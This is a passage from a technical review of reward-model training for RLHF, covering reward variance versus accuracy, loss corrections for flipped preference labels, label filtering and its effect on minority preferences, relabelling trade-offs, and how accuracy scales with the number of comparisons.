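Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a better explanation of how a less accurate reward model can train a better policy. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average for that prompt. If the responses the policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score, the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The spread of these scores is called reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

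They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a public reward model called ArmoRM to provide the gold scores. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and those from UltraFeedback. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale, so the variances are comparable. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

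| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, using one of the trained reward models raised the gold score faster than using the gold reward model. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in gold score was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 for a measure that averaged variance with accuracy on both sets of responses. The negative correlation does not show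 that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison includes at most seven reward models, and Razin and colleagues deliberately made one of them accurate but slow to improve the policy.

Accuracy became more important with longer training. The gold score leveled off sooner with the trained reward models and could eventually fall. Variance also doesn't matter for best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always best. Label flips reduce variance, but rescaling the scores reverses any uniform shrinkage. The lasting damage comes from flips that make it harder for the reward model to distinguish among the responses the policy writes.

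*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) goes further and claims that some reward errors do not harm training at all. For example, overrating a bad answer that the policy almost never writes lowers accuracy but does little damage under light optimization. The padding example shows why the same error can do serious damage under strong optimization.

### Why the findings differ

A reward model's accuracy can predict the trained policy's quality well in one study and poorly in another because the differences between the reward models vary by study. In the main experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward models differ mainly in how many randomly flipped labels they learned from, so lower accuracy means more of the same kind of error. When reward models also differ in variance or in which responses they overrate, two with the same accuracy can train very different policies.

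How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy results also depends on the test pairs. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy of the five on that dataset but the lowest on the policy's own responses. Reward models of this kind were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause overoptimization. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing on responses by the model they were training. The quality of the test responses mattered more in their experiments. Accuracy on pairs whose preferred response ranked high predicted PPO results best, probably because PPO pushes the policy toward such responses.

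In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models and let visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the results, to test how well benchmark scores predict people's opinions of the finished policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 recent votes by 6,120 people and questions with checkable answers. Of the metrics they compared, accuracy on the benchmark's human votes best predicted the policies' ratings. But among top reward models, higher scores on the older RewardBench went with worse policies. These findings do not conflict, because RewardBench measures accuracy on a different set of responses, arranged in curated pairs.

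*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original benchmark's material with new human prompts and harder comparisons, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. The scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results, but for PPO a good score is necessary but not sufficient, because the match between reward model and policy also matters. Average scores may still be the wrong summary, since *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which emphasize a reward model's weak results, predict policy quality better. This would make sense if optimization pushes policies toward the responses a reward model judges least accurately.

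## Methods that correct for wrong labels

Most correction methods assume that wrong labels are scattered at random or stand out from the labels on similar pairs. In one comparison, changing the training loss to allow for random flips raised average reward-model accuracy by about two points when 20% of labels were flipped, but lowered it slightly when 40% were flipped. Filtering out suspect labels raised accuracy by five or six points. But filtering can also remove real preferences, because a label that contradicts the rest may come from someone with different tastes rather than from a mistake.

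### Label smoothing and the unbiased loss

Label smoothing trains the reward model as if each label had a small chance of being wrong. Write ℓ(recorded) for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on a label, and ℓ(reversed) for the loss with the winner and loser swapped. Label smoothing minimizes

(1 − e) × ℓ(recorded) + e × ℓ(reversed).

With label smoothing at rate e, training stops widening the score gap for a pair once the predicted chance of the recorded winner reaches 1 − e. For e = 20%, that is a gap of 1.39, so the network can't become extremely confident about a pair it has memorized. But flipped labels already shrink the gaps, and smoothing shrinks them further. With 20% of labels flipped, ordinary training reduces a true gap of 3 to 1.22, and smoothing at the same rate reduces it to 0.68.

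Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that removes the compression. The idea is to find a combination a × ℓ(recorded) + b × ℓ(reversed) whose average over random flips equals the loss on the true label. Since the recorded label is true with probability 1 − e and false with probability e, the average is

[(1 − e)a + eb] × ℓ(true) + [ea + (1 − e)b] × ℓ(false).

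The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving for a and b gives

unbiased loss = ((1 − e) × ℓ(recorded) − e × ℓ(reversed)) / (1 − 2e).

With the logistic loss, ℓ(recorded) − ℓ(reversed) is simply minus the score gap between the recorded winner and loser, so the formula simplifies to

unbiased loss = ℓ(recorded) − gap × e / (1 − 2e).

The extra push toward a wider gap is therefore the same for every label, at 0.33 when e = 20% and 2 when e = 40%.

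A third option is to minimize −log[(1 − e)σ(gap) + eσ(−gap)], the negative log-likelihood of the recorded label when labels are flipped with probability e. With the right e and unlimited data, this leads to the same rewards as the unbiased loss, but a single label affects the scores very differently under the two losses. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the recorded winner's score up relative to the loser's when e is 20%.

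| Loss | Label contradicts a score gap of 3 | No score gap | Label agrees with a score gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Unbiased | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Likelihood with flips | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

A wrong label pushes the reward model harder under the unbiased loss than under the ordinary loss, and the correction works only on average. If the better response is 3 points ahead and 20% of labels are flipped, a correct label gives a push of 0.381 and a wrong label gives 1.286 in the opposite direction. The average push is 0.8 × 0.381 − 0.2 × 1.286, or about 0.047, exactly what a correct label would give under the ordinary loss. The likelihood loss gives very little weight to a label that contradicts a gap of 3, because by Bayes' rule that label has an 83% chance of being flipped, if the gap is right.

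The unbiased loss becomes very noisy as e approaches 50%. For one comparison it takes one of two values, depending on whether the label was flipped, and these differ by gap / (1 − 2e). Its variance is therefore

e(1 − e) × gap² / (1 − 2e)².

At a gap of 1, this is 0.44 for e = 20%, 6 for e = 40% and 625 for e = 49%. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2e keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum, but this doesn't save any labels because the useful signal shrinks too. Under their bound, noisy data still needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as clean data.

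Memorization is also a problem. For a single label, the unbiased loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so a network that can fit every pair separately can drive the total loss toward minus infinity. Only contrary labels on similar pairs, early stopping, or a bound on the scores can prevent this. The proof relies on such a bound.

### Guessing the flip rate wrong

Developers rarely know e. If the recorded winner's share for some pair is q and the developer uses a guess e′, the unbiased loss fits a preference probability of

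(q − e′) / (1 − 2e′).

Suppose the true flip rate is 20% and the true gap is 3, so that q is about 77%.

| Guessed flip rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.22 |
| 10% | 1.65 |
| 20% | 3.00 |
| 22% | 4.18 |
| 23% or more | No finite value |

Underestimating the label error rate leaves the reward gap somewhat compressed, which is no worse than making no correction. Overestimating it by three percentage points makes the formula require a probability above 100%, so the gap grows until something else stops it. Clear-cut pairs fail first, while a pair with a true gap of 1 has a finite solution unless the guess exceeds 36%.

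Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing e by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on held-out labels. Agreement rates alone don't determine e precisely enough. For example, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers is consistent with any error rate from 16% to 27%. If a developer has to guess e, a low guess is better than a high one.

### How much the changed losses recover

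Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a simple writing task. GPT-2 Large, an early language model, completed film reviews from their opening words, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive reviews. The researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 comparisons. The table shows the final average true reward.

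| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 40% flipped, label smoothing | 40% flipped, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss recovered all of the lost reward with DPO and about three quarters of it with a separate reward model. Label smoothing helped the reward model but hurt DPO. But the conditions were close to ideal, because quality depended on one easily detected feature, the flips were uniform, and the researchers set the flip rate. The DPO runs also made fewer than two passes over the data, so the model had little opportunity to memorize it.

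Results on ordinary preference data are less impressive. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and the carefully curated Skywork-Reward. They flipped labels at random and averaged accuracy over the test sets of two of these datasets and three RewardBench scores. The last column shows results for their own method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, which filters labels.

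| Added flips | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss | Collaborative Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

At 40% noise, neither modified loss beat the ordinary one. This fits the theory, since undoing the compression mainly restores the size of the score gaps, which accuracy doesn't measure. The gains at 20% noise probably come from less memorization or from chance.

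### Finding labels that are probably wrong

A changed loss applies the same correction to every label. A method that can tell which labels are probably wrong can do better by dropping or reversing them. Reversing is often better in principle, because a label that is wrong 80% of the time becomes, once reversed, as useful as one that is right 80% of the time. Dropping the label loses that information, unless the label is as likely to be right as wrong and so has none to lose.

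Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for wrong labels by training ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. They then averaged the ten models' score gaps for each pair. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the rejected response scored higher on average, even though all ten models had trained on the opposite label.

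At one extreme, the average gap was 9.16 for a request for a singer's home address, where the chosen response refused and the rejected one supplied an address. It was 0.003 for a request to plan a running routine, where both responses only asked what kind of running or program the user wanted.

As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. If GPT-4 was right, reversing the labels on the lowest 500 would cut their error rate from 84% to 16%.

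They then split the training data into ten equal groups by average gap and trained a new reward model on each group alone. The models trained on the two lowest groups, which held the weakest 20% of pairs, did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two groups did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups improved the models trained on them.

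This is good evidence that the ensemble found a consistent pattern, but weaker evidence that the labels were mistakes. The researchers selected these pairs because their labels contradicted what the ten models had learned from the whole dataset, so a reward model trained on them alone was bound to do poorly on similar data. Whether correction appears to help also depends on the test labels. On the original human validation labels, the ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than those trained on reversed or smoothed labels. On labels from GPT-4, the corrected reward models were more stable and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary reward model had fitted the noise in the human labels, but it could also have learned real human preferences that GPT-4 doesn't share.

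In their experiments without a KL penalty, policies trained on the ordinary reward model moved away from their starting point rapidly and erratically late in training, while policies trained on corrected reward models moved steadily. GPT-4 Turbo judged the corrected policies' answers to harmful prompts much better, with a smaller gain on ordinary requests. The judge was again a successor to GPT-4, so preferences the two models share could have inflated the improvement.

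### Two reward models that filter for each other

Filtering labels during training removes the need to train ten reward models first. The simplest version computes the loss on each label and skips the labels with the highest losses. But this keeps wrong labels that match the reward model's own mistakes, and training on them reinforces those mistakes.

Collaborative Reward Modeling uses two reward models to reduce this problem. In each batch, each model selects the labels with the lowest loss for the other to train on. The method also sorts the preference pairs at the start of each pass, from large score gaps to small ones, so that both models learn from easy pairs first. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of HH-RLHF's labels, the method reached 74.4% on RewardBench, compared with 67.6% for one reward model filtering its own data and 64.4% with no filtering. On the HH-RLHF test set, the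 gain over no filtering was only about one point.

Most of the improvement was present before the researchers flipped any labels. On average, the method led ordinary training by 4.3 points with no flips and by 5.4 points with 40% of labels flipped. Over that range, it lost 8.7 points, almost as much as the 9.7 points ordinary training lost. Zhang and colleagues attribute the initial lead to errors already in the datasets. They also trained two reward models each time and reported the one that did better on held-out data, which would help somewhat even with perfect labels.

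The method also cannot remove every wrong label when 40% are flipped, because it discards only 30% of each batch. Even if every discarded label were wrong, 10 of the 70 labels left from every 100 (14%) would still be wrong.

Filtering did improve policies in a separate test. The researchers trained one reward model on the half of HH-RLHF with low, steady losses and another on the full dataset. They then compared the resulting policies' answers with reference answers. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer 64.3% of the time with filtering and 40.3% without it. On helpfulness prompts, it did so 40.7% of the time with filtering and 32.0% without it. Training the reward model on pairs with erratic losses and near-random predictions produced the worst helpfulness policy, which lost 47.4% of its comparisons. Training it on pairs with consistently high losses, the most likely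 to be mislabeled, produced a policy that lost only 30.0%. This second result is hard to reconcile with the below-chance results from the ensemble study, though the two studies measured different things and grouped the pairs differently.

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues tested after counting label errors with Cleanlab, also uses the content of the responses. A frozen language model turns each response into a vector, so that similar responses lie close together. The method then matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions for the same or similar responses. It matches only a set share of the data, choosing matches that keep the distance between responses and the difference between label and prediction small overall. The unmatched labels don't affect training. The best share to keep is roughly one minus the flip rate.

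With 20% of labels flipped at random, SelectiveRM explained 31% of the variation in HelpSteer's test labels, compared with 9% for ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it explained 77%, compared with 64%. Dropping labels without using the similarity between responses reached 28% on HelpSteer, so most of the improvement there came from dropping labels. The effect on a trained policy was smaller, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy's safety score rising from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. These experiments used yes-or-no labels on single responses, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the errors form a pattern that looks like a genuine preference.

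### Estimating an error rate for each comparison

Other methods keep every label but estimate how much to trust each one. R3M, the method behind Bukharin and colleagues' bound on deliberate corruption, adds a correction δ to each label's score gap and penalizes the total size of the corrections. As a result, most corrections stay at zero, and only labels that fit the reward model badly get a nonzero one.

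If the penalty equals λ times the size of δ, the best δ caps the label's push on the scores at λ. With λ = 0.3, a label that contradicts a score gap of 3 pushes with a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.95, while a label that agrees with the gap still pushes with 0.05. The wrong label still pushes in the wrong direction, but it can't overwhelm many correct ones. The penalty therefore suits rare, severe errors better than a steady 25% error rate across the dataset.

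*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a separate flip probability, e, for each comparison and uses it in the likelihood loss. A small logistic model computes e from the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is to the language model, and their implied rewards. Training alternates between updating this model and updating the policy. If e is above 50%, the label pushes the policy toward the response that the rater rejected.

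They tested the method with DPO on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia language model, using UltraFeedback. They used a randomly chosen formula, based on the same kinds of features, to decide which labels to flip, and kept the test labels clean.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss | Flipping-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
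| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the flipping-aware loss kept about 90% of its advantage over chance, whereas plain DPO kept about 10%. Assuming a single flip rate for the whole dataset was wrong here, and the unbiased loss fell below chance.

The test also favored the new method. The researchers flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold, so a model that learns this rule can reverse the flips. They made this harder by giving the correction model only the length features, but it was still the same type of model that produced the errors. More flips also give it more examples of the rule, which may be why accuracy was higher with 30% of labels flipped than with 10%.

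Real raters' bias would be harder to correct. The length features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, and neither shows which response is longer. The correction model can therefore learn that labels on long pairs are unreliable, but not that raters favor the longer response. On UltraFeedback's original labels, the method raised accuracy by almost five points over DPO, but the policy's win rate was about the same, at 66.9% against 67.0%.

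Estimating preferences and flip rates together is also circular. If response A wins only 30% of recorded comparisons, raters may dislike it, or they may like it and most of the labels may be flipped. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy learns the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the flip rates converge if the preferences are right. Neither result covers the case where both start out wrong. In practice, they let the language model learn general patterns first, then fit the flip rates, and only then alternate between the two. With 20% of labels flipped in a cleaner version of Anthropic's data, this warm-up raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6%.

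A Bayesian reward model is one way to avoid judging too hastily that a label is wrong. It keeps a range of plausible scores for each response, weighted by how well they explain the labels. Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the gap between the recorded winner and loser is equally likely to be −3 or 1. A model that used only the average gap of −1 would give the label a 40% chance of being flipped. Averaging the predictions over both possibilities gives 28%. The difference matters most when labels are scarce, because many different scores then fit the data. Exact calculation is impractical for a network with billions of weights, so developers approximate it, for instance by using an ensemble or by applying the Bayesian method only to the last layer. A Bayesian model still doesn't reveal an error that all raters share.

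### How filters delete minority views

Filtering out high-loss labels can damage a dataset that contains no mistakes. Suppose 80% of raters prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer brief ones, and each pair gets one label. A reward model that doesn't know who the rater was will give the detailed answer an 80% chance of winning. Its loss is then 0.22 on labels that favor the detailed answer and 1.61 on labels that favor the brief one.

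A filter that drops the 20% of labels with the highest loss removes every label from the minority. The remaining labels are unanimous, so the fitted gap in favor of detail, which was 1.39 before filtering, has no upper limit. Reversing those labels instead of dropping them is worse, because it records the minority as wanting the opposite of what they chose.

This is a realistic danger if *Diverging Preferences* is right that most disagreement reflects taste. With rater identities, a developer can check whether the filter removes far more labels from some people or on some topics than on others. Asking the same person again also helps to distinguish mistakes from stable tastes.

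Discarding disputed pairs can also make a reward model less accurate. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used pairs of summaries from OpenAI's summarization study that more than one person had judged. The 22 votes on one pair split 11 to 11, while all 22 votes on another went to the same summary. The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each.

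The set with a mix of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 randomly chosen test comparisons, and the set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match exactly.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
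|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The reward model trained on pairs with mixed agreement did best on coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge, but much worse than the high-agreement model on consistency with the source. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that high-agreement pairs differ so obviously that a reward model can rank them by superficial features. A small model trained to write summaries also matched reference summaries most closely in overlap when it used the mixed-agreement reward model.

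The evidence that mixing helps is limited. The test comparisons were a random sample, so they resembled the mixed set more than the high-agreement set. The random training set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set, yet the two differed by 0.34 on consistency, which suggests that many of the differences between training sets are unstable. The evidence against the lowest-agreement set is stronger because it did worst on every measure.

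The ensemble study also found that training only on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the largest average gaps did not produce the best reward model, because the model quickly fitted surface patterns. Label smoothing helped noticeably on those pairs. Gao, Alon and Metzler likewise found that a moderate confidence threshold improved policies but a very strict one harmed them. A filter should therefore remove labels that are likely to be wrong and keep pairs that are merely difficult.

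### Relabelling old pairs or labelling new ones

Developers can also reduce errors by paying for more votes. With an error rate of 25%, a majority of three independent votes is wrong when two or three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%.

The same three labels could instead go to three different pairs. If a clean label on a near-tie counts as one unit of information, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² units. The majority vote is then worth (1 − 2 × 0.156)², or 0.47 units, while three single labels are worth 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.25)², or 0.75 units.

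| Error rate of one label | Error rate of three-vote majority | Units from three votes on one pair | Units from three pairs with one label each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.89 | 1.92 |
| 16% | 6.9% | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| 25% | 15.6% | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Labeling new pairs is better than collecting three votes on the same pair at every error rate, though the advantage is smaller when labels are very noisy. Repeated votes do worse partly because reducing them to one winner discards the difference between a 3–0 result and a less reliable 2–1 result. Keeping the vote counts raises the value of the three votes from 0.47 to 0.52 at a 25% error rate, still well below the 0.75 for three new pairs.

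Collecting several votes per pair can still be worthwhile when pairs are expensive, as when experts write the prompts or each response takes a long computation. If producing a pair costs c times as much as one label, three votes on one pair cost c + 3 and three new pairs with one label each cost 3c + 3. At a 25% error rate, a majority vote of three gives more information per dollar once c exceeds about 1.25. This calculation assumes that errors on similar pairs average out, so voting has a further advantage if the network memorizes individual labels. Repeated votes are also useful for test sets, because each test label has to be right for its particular pair.

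Developers don't have to relabel every pair, because extra votes are most useful on the labels that a filter can't classify as right or wrong. If a filter leaves a label with even odds of being right, a fresh vote on that pair adds 0.25 units of information, the same as a vote on a new pair, without requiring a new pair. If the filter puts the chance of an error at 70%, reversing the label captures some of the information without another vote, so a fresh vote adds only 0.18 units.

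## How accuracy grows with the number of labels

Labeling a new pair usually adds more information than labeling an old one again, but each extra pair adds less than the one before. Beyond several thousand comparisons, doubling the number typically raises a reward model's measured accuracy by about one percentage point. The best policy that can be trained with the reward model also improves slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A set of labels that suits the task can be more useful than a set ten times larger that doesn't.

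### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

The best-known evidence for a minimum number of labels comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of the rest. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Above 2,000, all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

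A reward model trained on less data also takes fewer training steps, so too few steps, rather than too few labels, could have limited its accuracy. The researchers tested this by training on 2,000 comparisons for four passes, which takes as many steps as one pass through 8,000.

| Training data | Test loss | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
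| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the loss more than five times as much as repeated passes over the same data did. The repeated passes hardly improved the loss and did not change the gold score after optimization.

A reward model can rank responses well and still have a loss near 0.693. If it ordered every pair correctly but with score gaps of only 0.01, its loss would be about 0.688. But best-of-N depends only on the order, and below the threshold, choosing the best of 1,000 responses with these reward models also brought little improvement, so their rankings must have been poor.

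The threshold may not be the same for every model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models did not need far fewer labels to cross it, but they warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup. All their reward models also started from GPT-3, a series of language models from 2020. On a narrow task, 2,000 labels can be enough for a useful ranking. Gooding and Mansoor trained a reward model on a random sample of that size, and it matched experts' ratings of summaries fairly well.

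### Gains per doubling

Above the threshold, measured accuracy tends to rise by a similar amount each time the data doubles. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8 points, roughly as much as tripling the number of comparisons would.

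Anthropic fitted a formula to its helpfulness data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, doubling the data adds 1.0 point, close to OpenAI's figure. With base-10 logarithms it would add only 0.45 points. The formula did not carry over to other data. When Anthropic trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy changed so sharply between models with a few hundred million and a few billion parameters that no simple formula fitted.

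Noisy test labels make the gains look smaller than they are. With about 17% of the summarization test labels wrong, a measured gain of 1.1 points corresponds to a true gain of about 1.7. The gains also have to shrink as measured accuracy approaches its ceiling of about 83%.

Shen and colleagues found that extra data helps more on some datasets than on others. Accuracy rose more per doubling of the data on SafeRLHF than on the other three datasets, by an average of 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the starting model. Reward models trained on SafeRLHF needed at least half of the data to reach 95% of their full-data accuracy, whereas those trained on HH-RLHF needed only 10% to 25%. SafeRLHF's small size does not explain the difference, since LMSYS is about the same size.

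If full accuracy on HH-RLHF is 70%, 95% of that is 66.5%, a drop of 3.5 points. Keeping only 10% to 25% of the data means halving it 2 to 3.3 times, so each halving lowers accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points. This roughly matches Anthropic's formula for the same kind of data.

Shen and colleagues also found that their 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the labels than their smaller models did, the opposite of what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. The two results may describe different stages of learning. A stronger model learns the main pattern from its first few thousand labels, so its accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off.

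### When a smaller dataset wins

Adding more data from the same source helps less when the test data comes from a different source. On RewardBench, Shen and colleagues found that enlarging a dataset often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. At every size they tried, UltraFeedback was the best of the four datasets for ordinary chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on the safety questions.

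Random labelling errors can't explain a difference this large. At the 24.5% error rate implied by Anthropic's agreement figures, 140,000 comparisons of near-ties still hold as much information as 36,000 correctly labelled ones. Even if all of SafeRLHF's labels were correct, HH-RLHF would have more than three times as much information. A more likely explanation is that SafeRLHF's pairs are more similar to the test pairs.

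A comparison of equal-sized datasets leads to the same conclusion. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs of posts from each of three online forums, treating the post with more net votes as preferred. The reward model trained on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, scored 84.4 on RewardBench, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A version trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 83.3, so the subject of the posts apparently mattered less than how carefully people wrote and voted.

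They then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The loss kept falling as the data grew on tests with planted flaws, such as factual errors or well-written answers to the wrong question, but showed no clear trend on tests of people's subjective preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that this was partly because some of the raters behind the subjective tests favored long or elaborate answers, while the reward model became more neutral about style as training went on. If so, the extra votes taught the model what Stack Exchange users value, which only partly matches what other raters value.

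### The square-root-log law

Accuracy doesn't determine how good a policy the labels can support, so Aouad and colleagues asked that question directly. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. A policy sees M comparisons and then picks a relevant response, moving no further than a KL divergence of K from its starting point. They prove that its average improvement over the starting policy is at most

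s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and the proof treats them separately.

The first half of the proof concerns optimization. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward it gets is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality for KL divergence then gives, for any positive number t,

t × improvement ≤ K + t²s²/2.

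We divide by t and set t = √(2K)/s, which minimizes the right-hand side and gives improvement ≤ s√(2K). This bound holds even if the policy is chosen with perfect knowledge of every reward.

The M labeled comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the labels give no information about the rest. Even with the exact rewards of those 2pM responses, the policy could do no better than pick the best one. The average maximum of that many normal draws grows slowly with the number of draws. The best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9. In general, the average maximum is at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

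Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and rank them completely. The policy then picks the best of roughly p√(2M) relevant responses instead of 2pM. Taking a square root only halves a logarithm, so for large datasets the improvement is at least 71% of the maximum.

Random label noise does not change the form of the law. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the developer can rank the responses by the share of comparisons each one won, and the errors average out as each response is compared with more of the others. The bound in the proof is too loose to help much in estimating how many labels this takes. When the noise scale equals the spread of the rewards, the bound on the improvement lost to noise is still more than 30,000 standard deviations at 300,000 comparisons.

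The proof's model also leaves out generalization, the main thing a reward model does. There, labels give no information about a response that nobody compared, while a trained network scores new responses by their resemblance to old ones. The share p stands in for generalization, but no one knows its value for a real dataset. The law therefore needs experimental support before anyone relies on it for trained reward models.

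### Testing the law from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the responses. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each one on 128 new prompts by best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any N.

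For the smallest reward model with clean labels, growth in proportion to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results therefore rule out growth in proportion to √M or M but hardly distinguish √log M from log M. Those two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 over that range. Statistical tests favored √log M for the two larger reward models with clean labels, but not for the smallest.

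The same pattern held for an idealized form of reinforcement learning, in which each response's probability is multiplied by an exponential function of its score. However, no one trained a policy or used human labels. The largest N, 8,192, may also have been too small for the largest datasets. It corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, so a reward model that could withstand stronger optimization would not have reached its peak within this range.

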